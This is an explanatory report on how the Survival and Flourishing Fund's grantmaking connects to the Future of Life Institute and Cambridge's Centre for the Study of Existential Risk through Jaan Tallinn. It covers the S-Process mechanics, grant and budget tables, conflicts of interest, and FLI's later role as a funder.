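# How the Survival and Flourishing Fund relates to the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

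## The three bodies and their ties to Jaan Tallinn, 2012 to 2019

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who made his first fortune from Skype and has given heavily to work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States in 2014. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which began in 2019. CSER does research, FLI campaigns and makes grants, and SFF helps donors decide where to give.

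### What each body does

CSER, the oldest of the three, grew out of a conversation in a taxi. According to Hebden's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (2015), the philosopher Huw Price shared a ride to a conference dinner in Copenhagen in 2011 with Tallinn, who told him that he spent much of his time trying to get people to worry about AI. Price talked to the astronomer Martin Rees, the three met in Cambridge, and the centre's website went up in June 2012. Under Rees's influence, the subject soon widened to include synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. For its first years CSER was more a network than a physical centre, and in April 2015 it was still waiting for its first three postdoctoral researchers to start. It had to raise its own money, and its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, complained to Hebden of the misconception that a university "just gives you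 money" once famous people set up a centre.

CSER's work is academic. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, describes interdisciplinary research on extinction-level risks and possible remedies, with one project on extreme technological risk and another on extreme risks and the global environment.

FLI dates from March 2014. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* names five founders, Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute's *About us* gives its mission as steering powerful technologies away from large-scale risks and towards benefiting life. That mission is very broad, so the staff list is more informative about what FLI does. As of July 2026, the institute's *Our people* listed seven people under operations and grants and 20 under policy, including leads for the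 United Nations, Europe and US government affairs. Judging by its staff, FLI mainly works to persuade governments and also makes grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund": it collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors evaluate them, and passes their recommendations to donors. It also has a donor-advised fund (DAF) in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, runs the software and handles some of the payments. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at Berkeley, set SFF up with Tallinn's support and helped design its evaluation procedure.

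### Tallinn's place in each

Tallinn's formal role at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is advisory. At the end of 2024, *Jaan Tallinn*, his profile on the centre's website, listed him as co-founder and member of the advisory board. He was also CSER's first donor. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a "generous donation" from him with setting up the centre.

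According to the July 2026 list, Tallinn is still on FLI's board of directors, which consists of the institute's five founders. Tegmark chairs the board.

SFF's website introduces Critch as its founder and Ethan Ashkie as chief executive of the sister company. It lists Tallinn as a Funder, SFF's word for a donor whose money a round allocates, but his role is larger than that title suggests. In a 2021 round whose procedure a participant later described in detail, Tallinn was the largest donor and chose the pool of candidates for the evaluating group, with some input from other Funders and a random element in the final selection. The sums have grown a good deal since the early days. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants to end recipients in 2024, and he pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. Tallinn therefore probably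 influences the most money through SFF, the body where he has the least formal standing.

### How the S-Process works

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The people who evaluate applications are Recommenders, and they never vote on whether an applicant deserves a grant. Each instead states how much good an extra dollar would do at each level of funding, and software works out what follows. In outline, as the process stood in 2021:

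1. Recommenders read the applications and declare conflicts of interest. Anyone with a conflict stays out of the discussion of that applicant, beyond answering questions, and cannot fund it.
2. For every applicant, each Recommender sets three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. One of the "applicants" is a dummy that stands for keeping the money until a later round.
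3. The Recommenders meet several times, argue mainly about the cases where they disagree most, and revise their curves until a deadline locks them.
4. The Funders decide how much money should flow through each Recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement* describes them as setting value functions of their own, one for deferring to each Recommender.
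5. The software then plays the Recommenders' parts. They take turns, and at each turn the program gives $1,000 on that Recommender's behalf to whichever applicant promises the most from the next dollar, until the money runs out.

If the curve is a straight line, the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*M*), where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *M* is the point where extra money becomes useless. After the first $100,000, the next dollar is worth 90% as much as the first to an applicant that could use $1 million, but only 50% as much to one that could use $200,000. The formula therefore favours applicants with a believable plan for spending a lot, even when a smaller rival's first dollar would do just as much good.

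This invented example uses steps of $10,000 instead of $1,000. Two Recommenders, A and B, consider a laboratory, a journal and a summer school. The Funders route $40,000 through A and $20,000 through B. Each cell shows the value of the next dollar once the applicant has received $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 from anyone.

| Applicant (invented) | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
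| Journal | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 3, 1 |
| Summer school | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 0 |

A goes first and gives $10,000 to the laboratory (10). B gives $10,000 to the school (8). A picks the laboratory again (8). B now values a second $10,000 for the school at only 4, so B picks the journal (7) and has no money left. A gives the laboratory a third $10,000 (6), then picks the journal (5) over the laboratory (4). The laboratory receives $30,000, the journal $20,000 and the school $10,000.

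The laboratory received the most money even though B thought it worthless. This is deliberate, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a design that favours projects at least one Recommender is excited about over projects everyone finds acceptable. The result also depends on how the Funders divide their money between Recommenders. If $20,000 went through A and $40,000 through B, with every opinion unchanged, all three applicants would end with $20,000.

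Funders may also make grants that the process did not endorse. An amount in SFF's grant table is therefore a recommendation, which a donor may supplement, and not proof of payment. The conflict rule in the first step applies to Recommenders, whereas Tallinn, a director of FLI and an adviser to CSER, takes part as a Funder.

### Early gifts, and the Oxford-Cambridge centre of 2015

The earliest documented funding is Tallinn's initial outlay on CSER, which a 2018 Popular Science profile of him, *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, puts at close to $200,000. The money paid for lectures, workshops, staff time spent applying for grants, and part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, which CSER bought from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Tallinn told the magazine he wanted a centre that also studied climate change and nuclear war because those subjects were "gateway drugs" that would draw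 respectable people towards the danger from AI.

By then Tallinn was donating to 11 organizations. The profile lists his totals for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (more than $600,000) and FHI (more than $310,000), but not for FLI. FLI's funding soon grew much larger, because Elon Musk pledged it $10 million in January 2015.

The earliest known FLI money with a Cambridge connection came from Musk's pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million for 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large US grantmaker, supplied the funds. The largest grant, $1,500,000, was for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", with Nick Bostrom of Oxford, FHI's founder, as principal investigator.

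The applicants wanted a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre to develop AI policies for governments and companies. Their summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, cited nuclear fission as a case where policy had lagged behind the technology. It argued that safety strategies for superintelligent machines might take decades to put in place, so the work had to start before anyone could build such machines.

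CSER's share of this grant is unknown because neither university published how the money was divided. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER, the programme's largest, and CSER announced that the two would "together" receive it. That is consistent with the $1.5 million figure, which was worth roughly £950,000 at the mid-2015 exchange rate. CSER's role in leading the joint centre is clearer, since its *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) named Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the leaders. However, FLI's own project page, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), listed the whole $1.5 million under Bostrom's name and called him the centre's director. The £1 million should therefore not be recorded as an FLI grant to CSER, which was a partner in a grant that Oxford led.

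Tallinn had co-founded both FLI, which awarded the grant, and CSER, one of its two recipients, but the money was not his. FLI's announcement quotes him and lists his FLI email address among the press contacts, though it does not mention him having any role in choosing the winners. Oxford said the selection involved a thorough academic review.

### From BERI to SFF

Tallinn's own giving became more organized through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that Critch founded and that incorporated in February 2017. Its original purpose was to help AI safety researchers. In a grant proposal that year, BERI (2017) offered them inexpensive practical support, on the theory that this would make them more productive and better motivated. BERI began making grants a few months later.

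Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a chronology that draws mainly on BERI's own posts, dates the start of the grants programme to 25 September 2017. The first two recipients, FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each received $100,000. In October BERI gave FLI another $50,000. In December Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million.

The two grants to FLI, which Tallinn helped to found, totalled $150,000. Both came before his $5 million donation, so that donation doesn't show that he funded them. He may well have given to BERI earlier in the year. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his total support at more than $7 million by July 2022, which is consistent with an earlier gift. But Rice's entries do not establish one, so Tallinn's part in the two FLI grants remains an inference.

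FLI was also far from BERI's main beneficiary. In January 2018, after receiving Tallinn's gift, BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley group that teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a venue. Rice's chronology, which ends that April, lists no BERI grant to CSER. BERI kept distributing Tallinn's donations for more than a year afterwards, so it may have made one later.

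On 27 August 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019) relayed BERI's announcement that it would stop making grants to charities from Tallinn's donations and that one or more separate teams or processes would take over. BERI planned to keep making some grants to individuals connected with its university collaborations. Critch, who had been central to the old arrangement, would oversee the move and probably go on advising Tallinn.

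At least part of that work moved to SFF. According to SFF, its first funding was a grant of about $2 million in 2019 from BERI's programme for organizations, which Tallinn's donations had paid for. The charity changed, but the donor and the chief organizer stayed the same. BERI later applied to SFF for funding and had received more than $1.6 million from it by July 2022.

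## SFF's grants to FLI and CSER, 2019 to 2021

Two of the six grants in the earliest round SFF lists, from the third quarter of 2019, were for FLI and CSER, both of which Tallinn had helped create. By mid-2021, SFF had recommended $640,000 for FLI and $255,000 for CSER through its rounds, plus $57,000 for BERI's collaboration with CSER.

### Every grant, by round and source

Each round is named for its year and its quarter or half-year. "SFF DAF" means SFF's own donor-advised fund. Jed McCaleb, the third source, is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who took part as a Funder from 2020.

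| Round | Recipient | Source | Recommended amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | FLI | SFF DAF | $130,000 | FLI |
| 2019-Q3 | CSER | SFF DAF | $40,000 | University of Cambridge |
| 2019-Q4 | CSER | SFF DAF | $50,000 | Cambridge in America |
| 2019-Q4 | CSER | Tallinn | $20,000 | Cambridge in America |
| 2020-H1 | FLI | SFF DAF | $100,000 | FLI |
| 2020-H1 | FLI | Tallinn | $30,000 | FLI |
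| 2020-H1 | FLI | McCaleb | $10,000 | FLI |
| 2020-H1 | BERI-CSER collaboration | Tallinn | $20,000 | BERI |
| 2020-H2 | FLI | SFF DAF | $23,000 | FLI |
| 2020-H2 | FLI | Tallinn | $347,000 | FLI |
| 2021-H1 | CSER | Tallinn | $145,000 | Cambridge in America |
| 2021-H1 | BERI-CSER collaboration | Tallinn | $37,000 | BERI |

All but one of these rows are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table as it stood in November 2026. The exception, Tallinn's $20,000 for CSER in 2019-Q4, comes from the fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). Without it, CSER's total would be $235,000. The announcement lists 14 other recommendations from Tallinn's money that the grant table also lacks, and the 15 total about $1.1 million. The omission looks clerical, since the table has only SFF DAF rows for that round. The same is true of 2019-Q3, so Tallinn may have given more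 in that round too.

Tallinn's own money accounts for $377,000 of FLI's total and $165,000 of CSER's. The SFF DAF supplied $253,000 to FLI and $90,000 to CSER. SFF started with about $2 million that Tallinn had donated through BERI. The two 2019 rounds recommended $1.8 million from the SFF DAF, which fits within that sum, so the 2019 grants very probably came from Tallinn's money whichever source is listed. By the end of 2020, the SFF DAF's recommendations had reached $3.1 million. Some of the later money must therefore have come from beyond the initial $2 million, and SFF's description of its start-up funding doesn't cover that money.

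The totals could be too high because, as SFF warned in its announcements, some grants might not happen if they proved difficult to arrange. They could also be too low, because a Funder could make a grant that a Recommender had vetoed, and SFF would then leave it off the list.

### Routes to Cambridge

In 2019-Q3 SFF named the University of Cambridge as the receiving charity for CSER's grant. In 2019-Q4 and 2021-H1 it instead named Cambridge in America, a US charity that raises money for the university, probably because a US donor-advised fund can give to a US charity with much less paperwork than to a foreign university. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) was open only to charities and to organizations hosted by a charity.

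The third route was BERI, which, unlike the other two, spends the money on help for the research group instead of giving it to the university. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker from the effective altruism movement, gave BERI $14,838 in its first months. According to the fund's *March 2017* (2017), BERI stayed independent of any university so that it could serve several groups and act faster than a university could.

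The clearest list of such help describes BERI's work with another group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. When Open Philanthropy recommended $403,890 for BERI in 2017, mainly for this work, BERI had already provided web development and event coordination. It was considering hiring research engineers, software developers and illustrators as contractors or part-time employees. Open Philanthropy had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly. For example, a group that needs a web developer for six weeks may have to use a hiring procedure designed for long-term jobs. In a later grant for BERI's university programme, Open Philanthropy described the services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

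BERI offers these services free to the groups it works with, so the $57,000 paid for help to CSER without adding to CSER's own funds. It therefore belongs in a separate total. SFF labelled both grants as general support of the collaboration, which left BERI and CSER to decide what to buy.

### The grants beside each body's budget

ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer publishes the annual totals from FLI's US tax returns. The table below shows them alongside the SFF recommendations and the general-support grants that Open Philanthropy lists for the same years.

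| Year | FLI revenue | FLI expenses | Recommended in SFF rounds | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2,720,278 | $2,991,793 | – | $250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,383,219 | $1,278,585 | $130,000 | $100,000 |
| 2020 | $482,479 | $468,809 | $510,000 | $176,000 |

SFF's 2019 recommendation equaled about 5% of FLI's revenue. In 2020 that revenue fell by four-fifths, and SFF's rounds recommended more for FLI than it spent that year. FLI still ended 2020 with net assets of $2.36 million, or about five years of spending at the 2020 rate.

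Grants to FLI from SFF's 2020 rounds and Open Philanthropy total $686,000, but FLI reported only about $482,000 in contributions for 2020, so at least $204,000 must have arrived in another year or not at all. The best explanation is that SFF paid the second round's grants late. It planned to distribute the money in December, according to its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020), and a delay of a few weeks would have moved FLI's $370,000 into 2021. In that case, the two funders would account for $316,000 of FLI's 2020 contributions and other donors for the remaining $166,000, which is plausible.

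The published tax data cannot confirm this because they include neither donors nor payment dates. A late payment of $370,000 would not be noticeable in the 2021 data either, because FLI's contributions jumped to $670 million that year. The $640,000 is therefore the total of recommended grants, and FLI probably received most or all of it.

Open Philanthropy, which is not backed by any of FLI's founders, made five general-support grants to FLI up to 2020, totaling $726,000, and a separate grant for work on AI risk. In 2019 and 2020 it gave FLI $276,000, less than half of what SFF's rounds recommended. SFF had become the larger of the two supporters, but FLI could also win support from a large funder independent of Tallinn.

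The importance of $255,000 to CSER is harder to judge, because the centre is part of a university and files no tax return of its own. On a rough estimate, the money would employ one postdoctoral researcher for three or four years, which would help a small centre but not be enough to run it.

CSER also had other funders. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a project on assessing and managing catastrophic risks from new technologies, described in its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) includes a much smaller grant of $6,917 for a research assistant to two CSER researchers, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. Both funders paid for something specific, while SFF's grants to CSER were all general support. That probably made SFF's grants more valuable to the centre than their size suggests.

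CSER was never one of SFF's priorities. Even in 2021-H1, CSER's best round, it received about 1.5% of the $9.8 million that SFF recommended. The *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a recommendation of $1 million, almost seven times as much, for the research group of David Krueger, an AI safety researcher elsewhere in Cambridge.

### The conflict of interest

Tallinn was funding grants to two organizations he had co-founded, and he helped govern one of them. FLI's tax returns list him as an unpaid director for 2019 and 2021. ProPublica's list for 2020 omits both him and Viktoriya Krakovna, another founder, but both are back a year later. It is more likely that the list is incomplete than that both resigned. The worry is that a founder may overrate his own projects, and that an apparently open competition may make a decision he would have made anyway look independently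 approved. Personal profit is not the concern, since FLI paid him nothing.

SFF's conflict rule barred Recommenders from funding applicants they had ties to, once the group had voted on each declared conflict. The detailed description of the rule dates from the 2021-H2 round, just after CSER's last grant, but SFF probably applied it in earlier rounds too. Other Recommenders could still support applicants with such ties, and people close to SFF did receive grants. In 2021-H1, for example, SFF recommended $898,000 for the Berkeley work of Andrew Critch, who had set up SFF.

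The announcements for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1 included no such rule for Funders. Besides weighting the Recommenders and making their own grants, Funders could talk to Recommenders outside the process. They could also make "some final adjustments" to the amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). As a Funder, Tallinn could therefore set the final figure for FLI even though he was one of its directors. An ordinary recusal rule would have required him to leave the room when FLI's application came up.

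SFF disclosed the source of each grant, so anyone could see that $347,000 of FLI's money in 2020-H2 came from Tallinn. His role at FLI was also public, though SFF did not mention it beside the grants. Each of the three rounds had six Recommenders. SFF named five in 2019-Q4, two in 2020-H2 and four in 2021-H1, and the rest chose to stay anonymous. SFF did not publish the weights that Funders gave to each Recommender, or the amounts before adjustment.

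One defence is that the Recommenders, not Tallinn, chose the recipients, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves them free to support applications outside the Funders' priorities. This defence has some merit. Any one Recommender could veto the endorsement of a grant, so FLI and CSER appear in these three announcements only because nobody in the group objected strongly enough to block them. The grants also don't look like a standing subsidy from a founder, since FLI received nothing in 2019-Q4 or 2021-H1, and CSER received nothing under its own name in 2020.

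The Recommenders' independence was limited all the same, because Tallinn had a hand in choosing them in 2021-H2 and probably before. The rounds of 2020 also allow a rough test, because three Funders were drawing on the same evaluations and only McCaleb's money had no link to Tallinn. These are the shares of each Funder's recommended money that went to FLI:

| Funder | 2020-H1 | 2020-H2 | Whole year |
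|---|---|---|---|
| SFF DAF | 15% | 4% | 9% |
| Tallinn | 3% | 13% | 10% |
| McCaleb | 4% | 0% | 2% |

McCaleb was clearly less keen on FLI, or on the Recommenders who favoured it. But the test is weak, because McCaleb's recommendations for the year came to only $500,000. Each further dollar counts for less in the S-Process once an applicant has received money from anyone, so a small Funder may have found FLI's needs already met. Tallinn's share was also lower than McCaleb's in the first round, which simple favouritism would not produce.

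Tallinn did later use his freedom as a Funder. A later SFF announcement mentions a "unilateral grant" from him to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on top of what the S-Process had recommended. The only MIT recipient in SFF's grant table is the research group of Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, in 2023-H2, so the extra money probably went to a close associate. To its credit, SFF disclosed the grant. For FLI's $347,000 in 2020, however, outsiders can't tell how much came from the Recommenders' estimates and how much Tallinn added. The defence is therefore stronger for the decision to support FLI at all than for the size of the grant.

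SFF has since added another group of advisers with interests of their own. In 2026 its sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, asked organizations that it had funded or worked with to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Their opinions are not binding, and the company shares individual answers only with its staff and the Funders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Neither FLI nor CSER is among the four named participants, but five others are anonymous. Three of the four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received recommendations in SFF's own 2026 round.

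As of November 2026, SFF's grant table lists no grants to FLI after the 2020-H2 round and none to CSER by name after 2021-H1. FLI no longer needed such grants after receiving a very large donation in 2021, and it later joined SFF's rounds as a Funder. Researchers at Cambridge continued to receive SFF money through grants listed under other names.

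## FLI becomes a funder, 2021 to 2024

FLI had about $2.4 million at the end of 2020 and $537 million a year later. Nearly all of the increase came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave the institute a holding of the meme coin shiba inu. By the end of 2023 FLI had paid for a new director at CSER and was funding an SFF round alongside Tallinn.

### What the gift was worth

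FLI's 2021 tax return, which the data site Intellispect reproduces, records $665.9 million in non-cash gifts. Public copies of tax returns leave out donors' names, but FLI's *Finances* calls Buterin its largest donor "by far", so nearly all of that sum must be his tokens. FLI then lost $123.6 million on sales of assets, which is why ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer shows $670.5 million in contributions for the year but only $549.5 million in revenue. FLI most likely recorded the tokens at their market price when it received them, then drove the price down by selling so many.

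Buterin expected FLI to cash out $10 million to $25 million, but it sold about $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a CoinDesk article reposted by MEXC. The headline's $1 billion appears nowhere in FLI's accounts and probably reflects a quoted price that no large seller could have obtained. Buterin attached no conditions to the gift and, according to FLI, has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

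The fortune stayed on FLI's books for little more than a year. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Grants to organizations | Total expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 670.5 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 372.7 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 9.2 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

### The $373 million of 2022

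Grants and investment losses emptied the Future of Life Institute's account in 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* shows $372.7 million granted to charitable organizations and $150.8 million lost on investments.

Just over half of the grant money is traceable. Kindora, a site that compiles grants from tax filings, lists FLI's US recipients but gives the wrong years for them. Grantable, a similar site, gives the number of grants in each tax year and the change in their total between 2023 and 2024, and only one way of dividing up Kindora's list fits both. On that reading, the 2022 grants were:

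| Recipient in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 |

These add up to $191.8 million, of which 98% went to two organizations FLI had just set up. The other $180.9 million has no known recipient. Kindora lists only organizations in the United States, so some or all of that money may have gone abroad, but this is a guess.

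Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from the SFF grantee Lightcone Infrastructure, exists to support the Future of Life Foundation, mainly by making grants. Its 2022 tax return, republished by Siviq, lists the same mission for both foundations and records $162,587,667 from a related organization, the exact amount of FLI's grant. Lightcone Foundation held $147.7 million at the end of that year.

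That return lists Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark as Lightcone Foundation's four directors, all of whom came from FLI's board. Tallinn's post was unpaid and took him an average of 0.1 hours a week.

Tallinn's position at the Future of Life Foundation is less clear. Cause IQ lists Aguirre as its president and Chita-Tegmark as its treasurer, and does not mention Tallinn. According to Lightcone's return, most of Lightcone's directors, meaning at least three of the four, also served on the Future of Life Foundation's board. Tallinn could be among them, but nothing confirms it. His documented role is therefore at Lightcone, which holds the money and which he controls jointly with three other FLI founders.

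### A small balance sheet with a large reserve behind it

At the end of 2023 FLI had net assets of $1.2 million, enough for less than four weeks at that year's rate of spending. A charity with so little money would normally be close to collapse, but FLI can ask Lightcone for more.

Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists grants of $4,250,000 and $21,050,000 from Lightcone to FLI. Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* records contributions of investments worth exactly those amounts, the smaller in 2023 and the larger in 2024. Apart from these, FLI raised about $625,000 in 2023 and $87,000 in 2024. FLI says on its website that it covered its deficit "out of our endowment", by which it evidently means Lightcone's money as well as its own, although the two are legally separate charities.

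FLI has since become more dependent on this arrangement. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show $45.2 million from Lightcone, about 99% of the year's revenue. FLI's total assets at the end of 2025 were still only $5.7 million, so its balance sheet is a poor guide to how much it can afford to give away.

By the same reading of Kindora's list, FLI gave Lightcone a further $6.5 million in 2023, more than Lightcone gave FLI that year. So only about $2.7 million of the $9.2 million that FLI recorded as grants that year went to other recipients.

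FLI's *2023 Annual Report* describes 16 grants to outside groups, totaling $8.6 million, but the amounts in FLI's accounts for that year are too low to include most of them. Either FLI recorded those grants in other years or the money came from another account. The second is more likely, because FLI and Lightcone had set aside $20 million at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation by the end of 2022.

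Half of that $20 million is a single $10 million grant from FLI to the community foundation. FLI reported it on its 2021 return and gave its purpose as "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". The grant is easy to misread because Kindora lists it under 2024 and SFF keeps its own DAF at the same foundation.

Lightcone gave the community foundation another $10 million in 2022 for a donor-advised fund it set up there, according to its return. Lightcone advises on the spending and monitors it. FLI's description of the 2021 grant is almost identical, so FLI probably made the same arrangement. FLI's return on Siviq shows that it also sent the community foundation $2.47 million in 2024 for projects FLI had chosen, including the youth campaign group Encode and the journalism funder Tarbell. None of these entries mentions SFF. The community foundation runs accounts for many donors, so using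 the same host is little evidence that two donors are linked.

### FLI's grant to CSER

In July 2023 FLI announced a $1 million grant to CSER, its first known grant to the centre in its own right. The money enabled CSER to fund its next director for a full five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Professor Matthew Connelly was to take up the post that month. If the whole grant went to the post, it came to $200,000 a year.

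FLI's single grant was more than three times the $292,000 listed in SFF's grant table for CSER and for BERI's collaboration with CSER. SFF had given general support, whereas FLI paid for the person who would run the centre for five years, which is long enough to recruit someone who already has a secure job.

According to the grant page, CSER could not have recruited a director of Connelly's calibre without FLI. This is a grantee's praise on its funder's website, so it warrants some caution. Still, CSER had to raise its own money from the start, and a million dollars for one senior post would have been hard to find elsewhere.

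Tallinn was again on both sides of the grant, as a director of FLI and a co-founder of CSER. The money almost certainly came from Buterin originally, unlike the SFF grants that Tallinn funded himself. But FLI's board has only five members, and FLI's conflict-of-interest statement names Tallinn as the one donor who does influence its positions. The grant page doesn't show who approved the grant or whether Tallinn stood aside, though he may have, since FLI has an internal conflict policy.

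### FLI and Tallinn as Funders in 2023

SFF's round for the second half of 2023 had two Funders, Tallinn and FLI. FLI, which had been an applicant three years earlier, now helped decide how much money to distribute based on each Recommender's judgment.

FLI funded four organizations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, and The Future Society works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. Oxford China Policy Lab studies the risks of US-China rivalry, and AI Impacts researches how AI may develop. The table compares FLI's grants with Tallinn's, based on the announcement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

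| Recipient | FLI | Tallinn: S-Process figure | Tallinn: expected through SFF | Tallinn: through Lightspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | $60,000 | $577,000 | $226,500 |
| The Future Society | $365,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | $1,000 | $13,645 | $0 |
| AI Impacts | $162,000 | $179,000 | $179,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,548,000 | $251,000 | $780,645 | $226,500 |

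The second and third columns of figures differ because of Speculation Grants, which SFF makes to some applicants before a round finishes. SFF deducts the early grant from the final recommendation and pays any remainder. If the early grant was larger, the applicant keeps all of it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already received $577,000, so Tallinn's later figure of $60,000 added nothing to its funding.

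Tallinn's early grants came on top of FLI's money. The announcement is unclear about whether SFF compared each early grant with Tallinn's figure alone or with the total from both Funders. But SFF calculated that the round's early and unilateral payments exceeded the recommendations by $2.51 million, and the individual rows add up to that amount only if the comparison is with Tallinn's figure.

Including the early grant and the Lightspeed money, Tallinn gave the largest recipient, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $803,500, slightly more than FLI did. In the S-Process figures alone, FLI gave it almost 13 times as much as Tallinn did. FLI was clearly the main supporter of The Future Society and Oxford China Policy Lab, while the two Funders gave AI Impacts similar amounts.

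Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that ran at the same time with different Recommenders. Tallinn was the largest Funder of both programmes, and many organizations applied to both. Lightspeed decided its amounts first, and SFF included them in its own calculation so that no organization would accidentally receive too much. Lightspeed's $226,500 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would therefore have reduced the Centre's claim on SFF's funds.

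Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, and SFF's own process recommended $9.16 million. SFF published both sets of grants in one table at Tallinn's request, which makes the round look about twice its real size. According to that table, FLI took no part in the Lightspeed grants. FLI's $1.548 million was about 17% of what SFF's process recommended.

FLI funded a much narrower set of groups than Tallinn, who gave money to dozens working on technical research, biosecurity and other subjects. Three of FLI's four grantees work on policy, which is also one of FLI's main activities. FLI may have trusted the Recommenders who favoured such groups, or the two Funders may have agreed during their final adjustments on who would pay for what. The announcement gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

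According to the same announcement, Tallinn unilaterally granted $1 million to Tegmark's research group at MIT before the round ended, while the S-Process recommended $223,000. FLI, whose president is Tegmark, contributed nothing to this grant.

### The 2024 round on AI chips

In 2024 SFF held a special round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), mechanisms built into AI chips so that others can verify or enforce rules on how the chips are used. A government could, for instance, check that a data centre was keeping to an agreed limit without having to trust its owner. FLI and Tallinn were Funders again, and Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, joined them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nine grants:

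| Recipient | FLI | Tallinn | Borgeson |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $493,000 | – | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | $254,000 | – | $17,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $209,000 | – | $24,000 |
| Mila, a research institute in Quebec | $23,000 | – | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $21,000 | – | $1,000 |
| Amodo Design | – | $1,094,000 | $135,000 |
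| Earendil, security layers project | – | $682,000 | $96,000 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure project | – | $547,000 | $17,000 |
| TamperSec | – | $376,000 | $85,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $2,699,000 | $400,000 |

All of FLI's money went to universities and nonprofits, and all of Tallinn's went to three companies. Borgeson supported all nine projects, giving $67,000 to those FLI funded and $333,000 to those Tallinn funded. The two larger Funders had supported the same four organizations in 2023, but this time they had no recipients in common. FLI's total was exactly $1 million, which suggests that it had set its budget beforehand.

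The division is so clean that it is unlikely to be an accident, but SFF's table gives no reason for it, and Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions only that FLI took part. It is therefore unclear whether the split was a policy.

Legal convenience could explain it. A US charity can give to another charity with little formality, but if it gives to a company, it must make sure the money serves a charitable purpose. Tallinn could fund companies more easily because Survival and Flourishing Corp can process some of his grants. On this account, the Recommenders judged all the projects together, and the Funders then divided the grants among themselves by the recipients' legal status.

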